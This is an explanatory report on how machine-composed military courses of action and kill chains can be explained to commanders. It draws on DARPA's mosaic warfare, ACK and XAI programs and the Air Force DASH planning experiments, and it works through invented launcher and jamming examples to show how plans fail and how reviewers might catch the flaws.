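# Explaining machine-composed military plans and kill chains to commanders

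## What is a machine-composed plan, and why is it harder to explain than a classification?

A machine-composed military plan is one that software assembles from the available units, sensors, communication links and weapons, and that a commander then approves, amends or rejects. Staff officers have long done this work by drafting a few candidate plans, comparing them and briefing the commander on the result. Software can draft and rank thousands of candidates in the time a staff needs for a few, and some of its plans will look unfamiliar to readers, but the commander is still responsible for the order. Explainable planning, a branch of artificial intelligence research that took shape in the late 2010s, studies how to explain to such readers what a plan does and why the software chose it.

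A commander could read a clear explanation of a bad plan and still approve it. The useful test of an explanation is therefore whether people who have it reject more bad plans without also rejecting more good ones.

### Basic terms

Military staffs call each candidate plan for a mission a course of action. It sets out who does what, when and with which assets. In *Mosaic Warfare*, a study sponsored by the US Defense Department's research agency DARPA, Clark, Patt and Schramm (2020) write that a course of action composed by software would specify the units, tactics and movements for each task.

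A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. According to Clark and colleagues, a single ship or aircraft carried everything needed for the first kill chains. Militaries later linked units in fixed arrangements, so that one could fire at a target another had detected. A kill web is a more flexible arrangement, a pool of sensors, communication links and weapons from which software can assemble many different kill chains. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Mosaic Warfare* gives the usual argument for kill webs, which is that one break can disrupt a chain, but a web still has other paths to the target. A course of action may be one kill chain against a single target or, in a large operation, hundreds of kill chains that all use the same aircraft and radio links.

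The planner is the software that composes the plan. It may use search, mathematical optimization, a learned policy (a rule for choosing actions that a program acquires through training) or a language model. Planners that search or optimize work from a planning model, a written description of the available actions, their conditions and effects, the starting situation, the goals and the objective. The objective is the quantity that the planner maximizes or minimizes when it ranks plans, such as the probability of success or the time taken. Plans from learned policies and language models are harder to explain because these planners may have no written planning model to inspect.

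Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, define a planning model as M = ⟨F, A, I, G, C⟩. F is a set of facts that can be true or false, and a state is the set of those that are true at a given moment. Each action a in the set A has preconditions, pre(a), which must hold before anyone can carry it out. Carrying it out makes the facts in adds(a) true and those in dels(a) false, so state s becomes (s \ dels(a)) ∪ adds(a). For example, firing a missile might require the facts "the battery has the target's position" and "a missile is ready", add "the target is hit" and delete "a missile is ready". I is the initial state, G is the set of facts that must hold at the end, and C gives every action a positive cost.

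A plan in this notation is a sequence of actions. It is valid if each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the final state satisfies G. It is optimal if no valid plan has a lower total cost. Both properties depend on the model, so a plan can be optimal in the model but poor in practice if someone entered a wrong fact or cost.

### Where the idea comes from

Software that composes kill chains got its present form from mosaic warfare, a concept that DARPA's Strategic Technology Office presented in August 2017. According to DARPA's *Strategic Technology Office Outlines Vision for "Mosaic Warfare"* (2017), other countries can now obtain technology comparable to American satellites, stealth aircraft and precision munitions, and a new military system can take decades to develop. The office therefore proposed combining cheaper, simpler systems on demand, much as an artist combines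 tiles. Tom Burns, the office's director, and his deputy Dan Patt coined the name, according to *DARPA Tiles Together a Vision of Mosaic Warfare* (Magnuson, 2018), an article for the agency's sixtieth anniversary. (The phrase "kill web" is older; Clark and colleagues cite a Navy interview on the subject from 2016.) Patt told Magnuson that once every sensor can feed every decision-maker, and every decision-maker can direct every weapon, the result is "thousands upon thousands of connections", and an enemy has to reckon with many possible combinations of attack. The commander has to choose among the same combinations.

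To help with that choice, DARPA set up the Adapting Cross-Domain Kill-Webs program, or ACK. DARPA's *ACK* page describes a decision aid that helps a mission commander select sensors, weapons and supporting units across space, air, land, sea and cyber operations, whichever service owns them. The method comes from online commerce. Units request the effects they need, and units that can supply them bid. An available asset "raises its hand", as DARPA's Timothy Grayson put it in C4ISRNET's *A weapon system raises its hand if available under DARPA program* (2020). The software was used in an Air Force demonstration between 31 August and 4 September 2020, in which an air commander had to respond to incoming cruise missiles. Colonel Dan Javorsek, the program manager, said in DARPA's *Creating Cross-Domain Kill Webs in Real Time* (2020) that the software analyzed thousands of options and recommended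 which assets the commander should use in the kill chain and how to direct them. That announcement is DARPA's own account and does not describe how the commander weighed the recommendation. A year later the contractor BAE Systems received another $6.5 million to develop its ACK software, according to Business Wire's *DARPA Selected BAE Systems to Advance Autonomy Software for Multi-Domain Mission Planning* (2021).

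ACK's design limits what anyone could explain. Suppliers in the marketplace offer an effect without disclosing how they will produce it, which protects sensitive capabilities, and Grayson described the requesting side as indifferent to the method: "How you get there, how you're going to do it, don't care." Flight paths come from a different DARPA program. A commander who asked why the software preferred one aircraft to another could therefore learn how the bids compared, but the reasons behind each bid would stay with the unit that made it. DARPA also lists as a difficulty that each domain has its own missions and authorities, which makes it hard to put a value on lending an asset to someone else's mission. Without an agreed value for the loan, the objective is unclear, and no one can say in what sense the recommended chain is the best.

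Clark and colleagues expected trust to be the main obstacle. They wrote that a control system of this kind could search combinations of units and tactics exhaustively and would sometimes propose approaches that a human staff would not normally consider. Such approaches might have a lower chance of success on paper but would surprise the enemy, and they suggested that explanations could help commanders accept them. But in their three wargames, players tended to accept the mock control system's force packages and tactics with little question or analysis, which Clark and colleagues attribute to the simplicity of the mock system and its units. Players' behavior in a game is weak evidence of how commanders would act in operations, but it is a reason to ask for explanations that help people reject a plan as well as accept one.

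### The launcher example

In an invented example, a mobile missile launcher has stopped in the open, and a strike must reach it within 20 minutes, before it drives off. Either of two sensors can confirm its identity and position. A camera drone takes 5 minutes and succeeds with probability 0.9, while a radar aircraft takes 12 minutes and succeeds with probability 0.8. Either a satellite (1 minute) or a relay aircraft (3 minutes) can then pass the position to a weapon, and both links always work. The weapon can be a fighter, which takes 10 minutes and hits with probability 0.8, or a missile battery, which takes 4 minutes and hits with probability 0.7. Assuming the steps happen one after another and succeed independently, their times add and their probabilities multiply. Among the chains that meet the deadline, the planner picks the one most likely to succeed, and the faster one if there is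 a tie.

| Sensor | Link | Weapon | Minutes | Success | Meets deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera drone | Satellite | Fighter | 16 | 0.72 | Yes |
| Camera drone | Relay aircraft | Fighter | 18 | 0.72 | Yes |
| Camera drone | Satellite | Missile battery | 10 | 0.63 | Yes |
| Camera drone | Relay aircraft | Missile battery | 12 | 0.63 | Yes |
| Radar aircraft | Satellite | Missile battery | 17 | 0.56 | Yes |
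| Radar aircraft | Relay aircraft | Missile battery | 19 | 0.56 | Yes |
| Radar aircraft | Satellite | Fighter | 23 | 0.64 | No |
| Radar aircraft | Relay aircraft | Fighter | 25 | 0.64 | No |

Six of the eight possible chains meet the deadline. Two of them share the highest probability of success, 0.72, and the tie-break selects the faster one, which runs from camera drone to satellite to fighter and takes 16 minutes. That leaves four minutes before the deadline for everything not included in the calculation, such as the time the commander needs to read the plan.

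The choice of plan depends heavily on the objective. A planner that minimized time would choose the drone, the satellite and the missile battery, which together take 10 minutes and succeed with probability 0.63. Both plans are correct for their objectives, so a commander who disagrees with one may be disagreeing with its objective.

The case fits the formal notation with one adjustment. Costs in that notation add, but probabilities multiply, so the modeler uses the negative logarithm of each probability as its cost. The drone then has a cost of 0.1054 and the fighter 0.2231, for a total of 0.3285, the negative logarithm of 0.72. The plan with the lowest total cost is now the most likely to succeed, and a very small extra cost per minute breaks ties. Representing the deadline requires a planning language in which actions have durations.

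Ten launchers of this kind, each allowing the same eight chains, give 8 to the 10th power, or 1,073,741,824, combinations. A reviewer who checked one combination every second, day and night, would need 34 years. If the launchers were independent, the reviewer could check only 80 chains, because the best chain for each launcher would belong to the best overall plan. This shortcut does not work when chains for different launchers use the same assets.

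Suppose there are two launchers, the fighter can fly only one mission, and the second launcher is beyond the missile battery's range. The drone and the satellite can serve both launchers. A planner that maximizes the expected number of hits will send the fighter against the second launcher and leave the first to the missile battery, for an expected 0.72 + 0.63 = 1.35 hits. A reviewer who looks only at the first launcher will see a kill chain with a 0.63 probability of success when 0.72 was available, and may well think it is an error, because the planner chose the battery only to free the fighter for the second launcher's kill chain.

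### How a plan differs from a label

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as the label "launcher" to an aerial photograph. Most research on explainable machine learning developed around classifiers. The usual explanation for an image, as Sreedharan and colleagues describe it, marks the pixels or regions that contributed most to the label. For a loan application, it gives the relative importance of the applicant's features. In both cases, the explanation refers to something the reader can also see. If the highlighted region is a shadow beside the vehicle, the reader has reason to doubt the label. Someone who knows what a launcher looks like can often judge the label from the photograph alone.

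*Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020) compares the two kinds of output in an imaginary self-managing telecommunications network. One program predicts that delay on the network will exceed its limit, and an engineer would want to know which features contributed most to the prediction. A constraint solver then looks for a new configuration. If it finds none, the useful explanation is a set of requirements that cannot all be met together, along with a suggestion of which to relax. If it finds one, a planner orders the steps of the changeover, and the engineer would want to know how good the plan is and which other actions were possible.

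Pointing works badly for a plan because its steps depend on one another across time. Sreedharan and colleagues observe that explaining a sequence of decisions by pointing would mean pointing at stretches of a shared "video history", which quickly becomes unwieldy. *Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) gives an example from electricity supply, in which a planner reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon. The step had no evident purpose at the time, and inspecting it alone would not have revealed one, because it prepared for the evening peak, when demand would be too high for the network to rearrange its flows.

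A plan offered as optimal also implies, unlike a label, that no alternative is better. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020), in *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, treat this as the core of the problem. The foil is the alternative that a person has in mind when asking about a plan. If the person asks only "why this plan?", the implicit foil is every other plan. By their definition, an explanation succeeds when it lets the person verify either that the planner would not return the foil for this problem or that the foil is no better than the plan by the criterion in use, such as cost.

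A classifier also compares alternatives, but it chooses from a fixed list of labels that a person could read through, and the other labels don't affect whether the photograph shows a launcher. The merit of the chain through the drone and the fighter, however, depends on what other chains are possible. If a better weapon becomes available, that chain is no longer the right one, even though its steps and probabilities are the same.

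A mission's outcome is also a poor check on the plan. A photograph's label can be judged right or wrong once the ground truth is known, but a single hit or miss does not show whether a plan was good. In the launcher case, the best chain fails 28 times in 100, and the worst of the six that meet the deadline succeeds 56 times in 100. To learn from experience whether the planner chooses well, a commander would need many comparable missions, which most commanders will not have.

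Plans are also harder to explain because people usually think about changing one step, and one change can force others. A commander who trusts radar more than cameras might ask for the radar aircraft in place of the drone. With that sensor the fighter arrives after 23 minutes, which is too late, so the weapon has to change as well. The best remaining chain uses the radar aircraft, the satellite and the missile battery, and its success probability is 0.56. Fox and colleagues show the same effect on a standard test problem in which two rovers have to collect a rock sample, a soil sample and a photograph and send back the data. In the planner's first solution, one rover takes the rock sample while the other does the rest, and the mission lasts 53 time units. They then supposed that a user had asked why the second rover did not take the rock sample, removed the first rover's sampling action and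 ran the planner again. In the new plan, the first rover stood idle while the second did everything, including transmitting all the data. The second rover had to empty its store before it could collect the soil, and the mission took 63 units.

A plan is also harder to explain because of the limits of the person reading it. Chakraborti and colleagues give two reasons a person may fail to see that a good plan is good. The person may understand the task correctly but be unable to work through it, as anyone would be with a billion combinations, and so need help with the inference. Or the person may judge the plan by a different understanding of the task from the machine's, in which case one of the two needs correcting. The highlighted pixels used to explain an image classification would not serve either purpose well.

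In one respect, plans are easier to explain than classifications. Fox and colleagues argue that planning is well suited to explanation because a planning model is written in terms that people who know the domain can read. By convention, the model describes only what can be done, not how to solve the problem, so a user can understand it without understanding the search. Most planners also reach the same decision every time, by a mechanism that at least their programmers can follow. An image classifier that has learned its own internal features has no comparable model for people to read.

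The advantage of a readable model is real but easy to overrate. Linear programming, a standard optimization method, is thoroughly understood, but Fox and colleagues concede that its results remain hard to explain without appealing to authority. Čyras and colleagues likewise deny that a reasoning system is explainable merely because it works with readable symbols. A planning model for ten launchers might fit on a few pages, and any staff officer could check it line by line and still not know why the third launcher got the relay aircraft.

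### Explaining the plan and explaining the choice

Someone who asks for an explanation of a plan may want to know what the plan does, why it includes each step, or why the planner chose this plan. Fox and colleagues distinguish making sense of a plan, which covers what it does and how its steps fit together, from explaining why the planner made its decisions. Researchers have worked longer on making sense of plans, by turning the planner's output into language or displays that people can follow and by tracing how one step makes another possible.

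For the launcher, a short narrative describes what the plan does. The drone confirms the target in five minutes, the satellite relays the position in one minute, and the fighter strikes ten minutes later. The preconditions explain why each step is there. The drone flies first because the weapon needs a confirmed position, and the satellite is included because the drone's report has to reach the fighter. These links are useful in a long plan, as the transformer example shows, but they are obvious in a short one, and Fox and colleagues warn against explanations that state the obvious. In their view, "Because it got me closer to the goal" does not explain why a system did something. They also rule out retelling the algorithm's steps, because the internal scores that guide a planner's search mean nothing to most users.

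The question "why did you do that?" is ambiguous when asked about an action in a plan. In a long plan, the person may have lost track of which later step the action supports, and naming that step is enough. In a short plan, the person can already see the connection and is more likely to mean that they would have done something else. The answer then has to compare the plan with one that contains the person's alternative, usually by showing that the alternative plan has a flaw or is no better. The comparison also has to use the right measure. Fox and colleagues point out that one plan may be longer but cheaper than another, so which is better depends on what time and money are worth.

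This difference matters to a commander who has to catch bad plans. The slowest chain that meets the deadline uses a radar aircraft, a relay aircraft and a missile battery, takes 19 minutes and has a success probability of 0.56. A program could narrate this chain fluently and correctly state that the radar aircraft is there to find the target, the relay aircraft to pass on the position and the battery to fire. The chain would still be the worst of the six. A commander who read only this account would have no grounds for sending the chain back, and might come away more confident in it.

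An explanation of the choice would expose that plan at once, because it would include the comparison with the drone and the fighter. But it would not reveal errors in the planning model. The planner prefers the fighter to the missile battery because the model gives the fighter a hit probability of 0.8 and the battery 0.7. If fog or a new air defense system near the launcher has reduced the fighter's true hit probability below 0.7, the battery is the better weapon, even though the arithmetic in the planner's comparison is still correct. A commander could catch that error only by questioning the 0.8, which would require seeing the number and knowing something about the weather or the air defenses that the model's author did not.

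## What do military planning tools produce now, and how do their plans go wrong?

The fullest public record of how software performs at military planning comes from a series of experiments that the US Air Force began in 2025, which compared software with trained crews on the same problems. The software was much faster every time. In one experiment, the best tool's plans also contained fewer errors than the crews' plans, though the conditions were hard on the crews. Officers involved in the series described mistakes in the software's plans that a reader could easily miss.

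### The DASH experiments

The Air Force calls these experiments Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* describes how they work. Each lasts two weeks and focuses on one decision a crew makes in battle, such as which weapon would best destroy a target. Air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons from a control center, first work through a simulated battle with the tools they use at their home bases. Software companies watch them, write programs to help, and try the programs on slightly different scenarios. The Air Force then measures how crews perform with and without the software.

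The participants are trained operators, so the results provide little direct evidence about commanders. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the series, told DefenseScoop (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026) that an air battle manager has no authority to order a space or cyber attack but prepares the options for the general who has that authority.

Elizabeth Frost, an Air Force research psychologist, told the Dayton Daily News (*Air Force advances AI tools*) that the average time to reach a decision fell sevenfold in the first sprint.

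DASH-2 took place in July 2025 and covered a step that the Air Force calls "match effectors", the choice of the best available weapon against an identified target. Six company teams and one Air Force team wrote software for it. Major General Robert Claude, who represents the Space Force on Ohlund's team, told reporters that staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated from these figures that the software produced 400 times as many plans per minute. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the official account, reports that two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in one hour, or some 300 per problem. Ohlund put the speed gain at sixteenfold in remarks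 that DefenseScoop reported, but Claude's times differ by a factor of 120, so the two officers may have timed different things.

They also described the quality of the plans differently. Henley reports that the software's accuracy was "on par with human performance", and Ohlund spoke of error rates "commensurate with human error". Claude said that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable" and that a person would have to check them for the foreseeable future. Both descriptions can be true, because the crews made errors too, but neither officer gave the crews' error rate. The only validity figure from DASH-2 is that about 70 percent of one vendor's recommendations were valid. Ohlund estimated that one fix to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 percent.

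The software produced about thirty times as many options as the crews did, so at the same error rate it also produced about thirty times as many flawed ones for a reviewer to find. For example, if 70 percent of options are valid, a tool that offers 300 for one problem includes about 90 flawed ones, while a staff that drafts three includes about one on average.

The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports an example of an error from Claude, in which the software pairs a target with a weapon that homes in on infrared light but ignores cloud, which can hide the target from the weapon's sensor. Such a plan looks sound because the target is right, the aircraft can reach it, and the weapon would work in clear weather. Breaking Defense observed that subtle errors are harder to catch than absurd ones and take more expertise to correct.

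Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in "all the checks and balances". Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the squadron that hosts the sprints, gave DefenseScoop a more specific cause, though he did not say which sprint he meant. He said some of the software's decisions were inaccurate because the Air Force had not given it any weather variables. A battle manager would have considered the weather without being prompted. The War Zone called such errors hallucinations in its headline, a word that usually refers to content that a language model has made up. By Finney's account, the software made nothing up but worked from an incomplete description of the battle.

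In DASH-3, held in September 2025, the software had to produce whole courses of action. Ohlund gave the example of a bomber that can approach its target by several routes, each with its own risks and needs for refueling, surveillance, cyber support and attacks on air defenses. Crews from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom took part, and the problems ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled Navy ship adrift at sea. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the software generated its courses of action in under a minute, and that 97 percent of those from the best tool were "viable and tactically valid". Crews without the software took around 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their courses of action met the same standard.

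Ohlund gave most of the caveats himself, in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The Air Force had deliberately chosen problems outside the crews' normal training and put them under time pressure. Most of the crew members knew air operations, but the problems also involved space, cyber and naval forces. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews also worked with unclassified approximations of the performance data they normally use, because approving new software for classified networks can take months.

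Crews and software received the same briefing package, about 20 pages that included the commander's intent (what the commander wants to achieve) and spreadsheets on missiles and jammers. People forgot or misremembered parts of it under pressure. The company with the 97 percent tool first put all the data into a consistent form for its software, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the narrative passages. Its result therefore reflects human preparation as well as the algorithm, and the published figures do not separate the two. Generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's framework for developing an executable plan. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operations.

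The comparison also favors the software. It sets the best of several tools against the crews as a whole, and neither account reports the other tools' scores, the number of plans, or the criteria for calling a plan valid. Weather, the factor behind the best-documented error of the series, entered the scenario only by hand, when organizers announced events such as an airfield closure or a delay. Ohlund reported that his team saw no hallucinations in DASH-3, but that doesn't resolve the problem raised by Claude's infrared example, because a tool can invent nothing and still send an infrared-guided weapon into cloud.

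The 48 percent figure also matters for review, because in operations people like these crews would have to find the flaws in the software's plans. In DASH-3, about half of the plans the crews wrote themselves did not work. Checking a plan may be easier than writing one, especially with time to spare, but the published results cover only writing.

Henley reports that operators came to trust the software. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, initially a skeptic, described some of its output as "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on, and said this had increased her trust. Her description suggests that she was finding and filling gaps in the plans, as a reviewer should. But this is one officer's recollection in an official press article, and her trust could have risen whether she was catching more errors or fewer.

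Neither official account gives the share of flawed plans that reviewers reject or correct (the catch rate) or the share of sound plans that they reject (the false rejection rate). Neither mentions a test of explanations. The data needed to calculate these rates may exist, because the 711th Human Performance Wing, a unit of the Air Force Research Laboratory, recorded the operators' performance, workload and teamwork during DASH-2.

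### The experiments of 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force ran an experiment that linked three programs in sequence (Henley, 2026, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). The first recommended actions a crew could take against a target. The second ranked the weapons or other capabilities that could carry out each action. The third added the support each pairing of action and capability needed, such as tankers or jamming. According to DefenseScoop, different companies wrote the three programs that ran in each simulation, and a program from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them.

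Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, said that a week earlier one tasking had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour, and that with the tool they completed five or six in the same time. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis of the data was still under way but the first trends resembled those of the earlier sprints. Henley gives no figure for validity.

The operators in this experiment were also told to probe the software's decision logic for limitations and report them to the developers, who sat directly behind them. According to Frost, the volume and quality of the submitted courses of action rose remarkably in the second week. This is the closest the Air Force's accounts come to describing people who catch flawed plans, but the operators were looking for faults in the software and could question its developers. A commander with ten minutes to judge a single plan would have a different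 task and would not have that help.

A plan is also harder to explain when it comes from a chain of three companies' programs, because each company would have only part of the explanation. If a commander asks why a plan uses a certain aircraft, the reason may be that the first program never listed an alternative action, that the second ranked the aircraft highest, or that the third needed it to support something else.

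The task in another sprint, in July 2026, was to build tools that recommend actions against targets and quickly generate courses of action, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026). Lieutenant Colonel Wesley Schultz said in the article that the scenario included changes to the rules of engagement while the crews were working. Software from the laboratory showed vendors and operators measurements of each trial as it ran. The article gives no figures from these measurements and does not report whether operators noticed faulty recommendations.

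### What tools in use show a commander

Unlike the DASH programs, which are prototypes, the Maven Smart System that Palantir builds for the Pentagon is already in wide use. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, estimates that it has roughly 80,000 users and reports that it helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran. The system gathers satellite images, drone video, radar data and reports on one map. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects a target that image-recognition software has detected and compares nearby strike assets by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user then picks one, orders the strike and watches the result. An algorithm can also propose and rank the assets.

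This display partly answers the question "why this plan and not that one", because a user can see that the aircraft ranked higher would arrive sooner or burn less fuel. The user could weigh other factors, such as the chance that an aircraft's weapon works in today's weather, only if the display included them. The demonstrations that CSIS describes feature time, distance and fuel, and a comparison on those three measures would have made Claude's infrared weapon look like a good choice.

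Language models are another source of plans. They help analysts interpret an enemy's intent and develop possible courses of action, according to a former technology chief of the Maven program, whom CSIS quotes from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. In a 2023 Palantir video, an analyst asks an assistant about the battlefield and receives proposed courses of action, though the video illustrated features that were still planned at the time.

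CSIS also writes that the system can speed up targeting without any loss of rigor or judgment, but its evidence concerns throughput. In one series of exercises, an Army corps with about 20 people in its targeting cell matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. This comparison does not measure how many poor recommendations the 20 people rejected, and a smaller cell has fewer people who can notice a mistake.

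In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a project to speed up this work with software agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. The agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds", according to *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, published by the Department of War (the renamed Defense Department). The contractors include Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra. The project is one of seven that the Pentagon set out with its new AI strategy in January 2026, according to Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*. A Pentagon intelligence security official outside the project told Washington Technology that keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge.

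The department promises that commanders will make every decision, because Agent Network does not select or strike targets on its own, and that the project will undergo rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight. Its announcement includes a commitment to present options clearly, but not to explain them further. The department could keep all these promises and still give a commander an option without listing its assumptions or comparing it with the next best choice.

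### Five kinds of flaw

An order to fire an infrared-guided weapon into cloud could have any of five causes. Someone may have entered "clear sky" by mistake. The planning model may not account for cloud. The objective may reward speed so heavily that a low chance of a hit hardly matters. The planner may have stopped searching before it found a better weapon. Or the sky may have been clear when the planner ran. The order looks the same in each case, but the remedy differs, and so does the information a reviewer needs to identify the cause.

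Wrong input data are probably hard to avoid at scale. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, studied how software could help with ammunition resupply and the daily planning of air missions. It found that the main obstacle was access to data, much of which exists only at individual units, often in slides or in spreadsheets that each unit lays out differently. CSET adds that a memorandum of 9 January 2026 from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gives the Pentagon's AI office authority to deal with the problem. If a battery fired half its missiles this morning but its spreadsheet dates from yesterday, a planner that reasons correctly from the spreadsheet can still assign the battery targets it cannot strike.

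Probabilities can be wrong in the same way, and they are harder to check than a count of missiles. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports on an earlier test of an experimental target-recognition program that did well in perfect conditions and badly after a subtle change. Its actual success rate was about 25 percent. The program was not a planner, but a planner could easily take an overestimate like this as an input. If the camera drone's probability in the launcher example were 0.25 instead of 0.9, the recommended kill chain would succeed one time in five, and the chain with the radar aircraft and the missile battery would be the better choice.

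The flaw Finney described was a factor missing from the planning model. The set of facts F in ⟨F, A, I, G, C⟩ contained nothing about weather, so no action could have clear skies as a precondition. An explanation drawn from the same model would also leave out weather. A reviewer can find the omission only by knowing that weather matters and seeing that nothing in the plan depends on it. This is easier if the software lists the factors it used.

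A planner with correct data can still produce a bad plan if its objective is wrong. The drifting ship in DASH-3 shows how this could happen. A commander who says "protect the ship" wants it to survive. A programmer who has to turn this into a number might count the attacking aircraft destroyed, and the planner would then send fighters after distant aircraft and leave the ship exposed to one that slips past. The DASH-2 task has a narrower version of the problem, because the best weapon for one target may be needed for another, as with the two launchers. Ohlund said after DASH-2 that he wanted the next round of software to show "opportunity gain/loss", meaning what a choice gives up elsewhere. An objective that leaves out such losses will rank plans wrongly even if all the data are right.

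Incomplete search means that the model contains a better plan but the planner did not find it. Six thousand solutions are a tiny fraction of the billion combinations that ten launchers allow. A planner can also miss good plans because of the order in which it works. The May 2026 software added support to one ranked pair after another, which can go wrong when the pairs need the same support. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two strikes could each use a single jamming aircraft. The first strike succeeds with probability 0.8 with the jammer and 0.7 without it, and the second with probability 0.75 or 0.3. A program that assigns support to the first strike first will give it the jammer, for an expected 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 successes. Giving the jammer to the second strike yields 0.7 + 0.75 = 1.45. A reviewer who checked either strike alone would find no error, since the first is more likely to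 succeed with the jammer and none remains for the second.

A plan that was correct when the planner finished it can become wrong when the situation changes. In the July 2026 sprint, the rules of engagement, which state when and against whom forces may use their weapons, changed while crews were at work. A strike that was allowed when it was planned may be forbidden minutes later, though the plan on the screen looks the same. An airfield may close, or a mobile target may drive off. Software that writes a plan in eight seconds can replace it just as quickly once someone notices the problem. Noticing it is harder, because a staff that receives hundreds of reports an hour has to know which ones affect the plan. It would help if the plan came with a short list of the facts it depends on, such as an open airfield, a clear sky and permission to fire across a certain line, so that the staff would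 know to replan when any of them changed.

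## What did DARPA's Explainable AI program find, and how much of it applies to plans?

The Air Force's accounts of its planning experiments mention no test of explanations. A few years earlier, DARPA had sponsored many such tests in its Explainable AI (XAI) program, which it announced in August 2016 and ran from May 2017 to 2021. Most of the software in the program had learned to recognize things in images, video or text, or to act in a simulated world, so the program is a better guide to testing explanations than to explaining plans.

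### Aim and structure

DARPA's 2016 call for bids, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, stated the program's goal as helping users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. Gunning, the program's manager, and Aha, of the Naval Research Laboratory, describe appropriate trust as knowing when to trust a system's recommendations and when not to in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, their report on the first year. A commander with appropriate trust in a planner would approve its sound plans and send back its flawed ones.

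DARPA funded work on explaining programs that learn from data because it considered them the most critical and most opaque parts of the new AI systems. Early AI systems drew logical inferences from symbols that people could more or less read, so a list of the inference steps could serve as the basis of an explanation. However, these systems were expensive to build and broke down in real conditions. Programs that learn from data did better, but users could not read their inner workings. A planner that searches a written planning model has more in common with the early systems.

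Eleven teams built systems that combined a learning program with an interface for presenting explanations. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, his slides for bidders, Gunning (2016) estimated that each team would probably receive $800,000 to $2 million a year. Another team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory evaluated the results. DARPA suggested several ways to make a learned program explainable. Developers could train a neural network so that its internal features matched things people can name, or choose a more readable kind of model, such as a list of rules. They could also leave an opaque model unchanged, observe how its output changed with its input, and fit a simpler model to imitate it.

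The developers worked on two challenge problems. In data analytics, a program classified events in video and other data, such as two trucks loading, and an intelligence analyst decided which findings to pursue. In autonomy, a program learned a decision policy through reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards) and used it to control a simulated vehicle such as a drone. According to Gunning and Aha, three teams worked on both problems, three on autonomy only and five on data analytics only.

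### What the autonomy problem covered

For the autonomy problem, DARPA's intended user was the pilot or operator who tests a new autonomous system and decides how the military should use it. Conditions in the field often differ from those the designers assumed, and someone will want to use the system on a mission nobody foresaw, so the tester would need explanations to judge whether it could cope. DARPA was mainly interested in explanations of high-level decisions, such as where to go next, and much less in the motor control that carries them out.

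In Gunning's slides, the system flies simulated missions and explains its behavior in an after-action review, and the operator then decides which future tasks to delegate to it. A commander approving a plan has to decide before the mission, and has to judge that plan rather than the system's general competence. Explanations that teach an operator over several missions that a drone handles canyons badly may be of little use to a commander with ten minutes to judge one flight through a canyon.

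Plans composed by search or optimization were within the program's scope, but bidders did not have to explain them. In its announcement, DARPA asked for test problems that would ideally emphasize reinforcement learning. It added that an autonomous system would probably also contain "planning, decision, or control modules", and that explanations "may cover" these as well.

Few teams went far toward explaining plans, judging by the projects that Gunning and Aha describe. The test problems included Atari games, simulated driving, the strategy game StarCraft II, drone flights and questions about images, and none involved composing a kill chain. The team led by the University of California, Los Angeles came closest. It represented a robot's task plan as a graph and wanted its software to explain what would have happened if the robot had acted differently, and why the chosen action was worth more.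 Gunning's list of questions that users ask includes "Why not something else?", which a commander with an alternative in mind would ask, but the program's teams mostly applied it to classifiers and learned policies.

### How the teams tested explanations

Gunning and Aha list five ways to evaluate an explanation: checking it against criteria for good explanations, asking users how satisfied they are with it, testing how well they understand the system, measuring how well they perform their task, and seeing whether they rely on the system at the right times. Psychologists call a person's understanding of how a system works a mental model, and a common test of it is to ask the person to predict what the system will do in a new situation.

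The teams compared four conditions. Some users had the system with its explanations, some had the same system without explanations, and some had only part of the explanations, to show which parts had an effect. A fourth group used the best available system that could not explain itself. DARPA expected a trade-off because the most accurate methods were often the hardest to explain, and this group was included because a team might have made its system explainable by making it worse.

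The five measures need not agree. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of 2021 slides by Turek, the program's second manager, reports a study in which radiologists saw example images chosen to teach them how an algorithm diagnoses a collapsed lung. They could predict the algorithm's answer better than the patient's condition. Predicting software's answer is useful, but it is a different skill from judging whether that answer is right.

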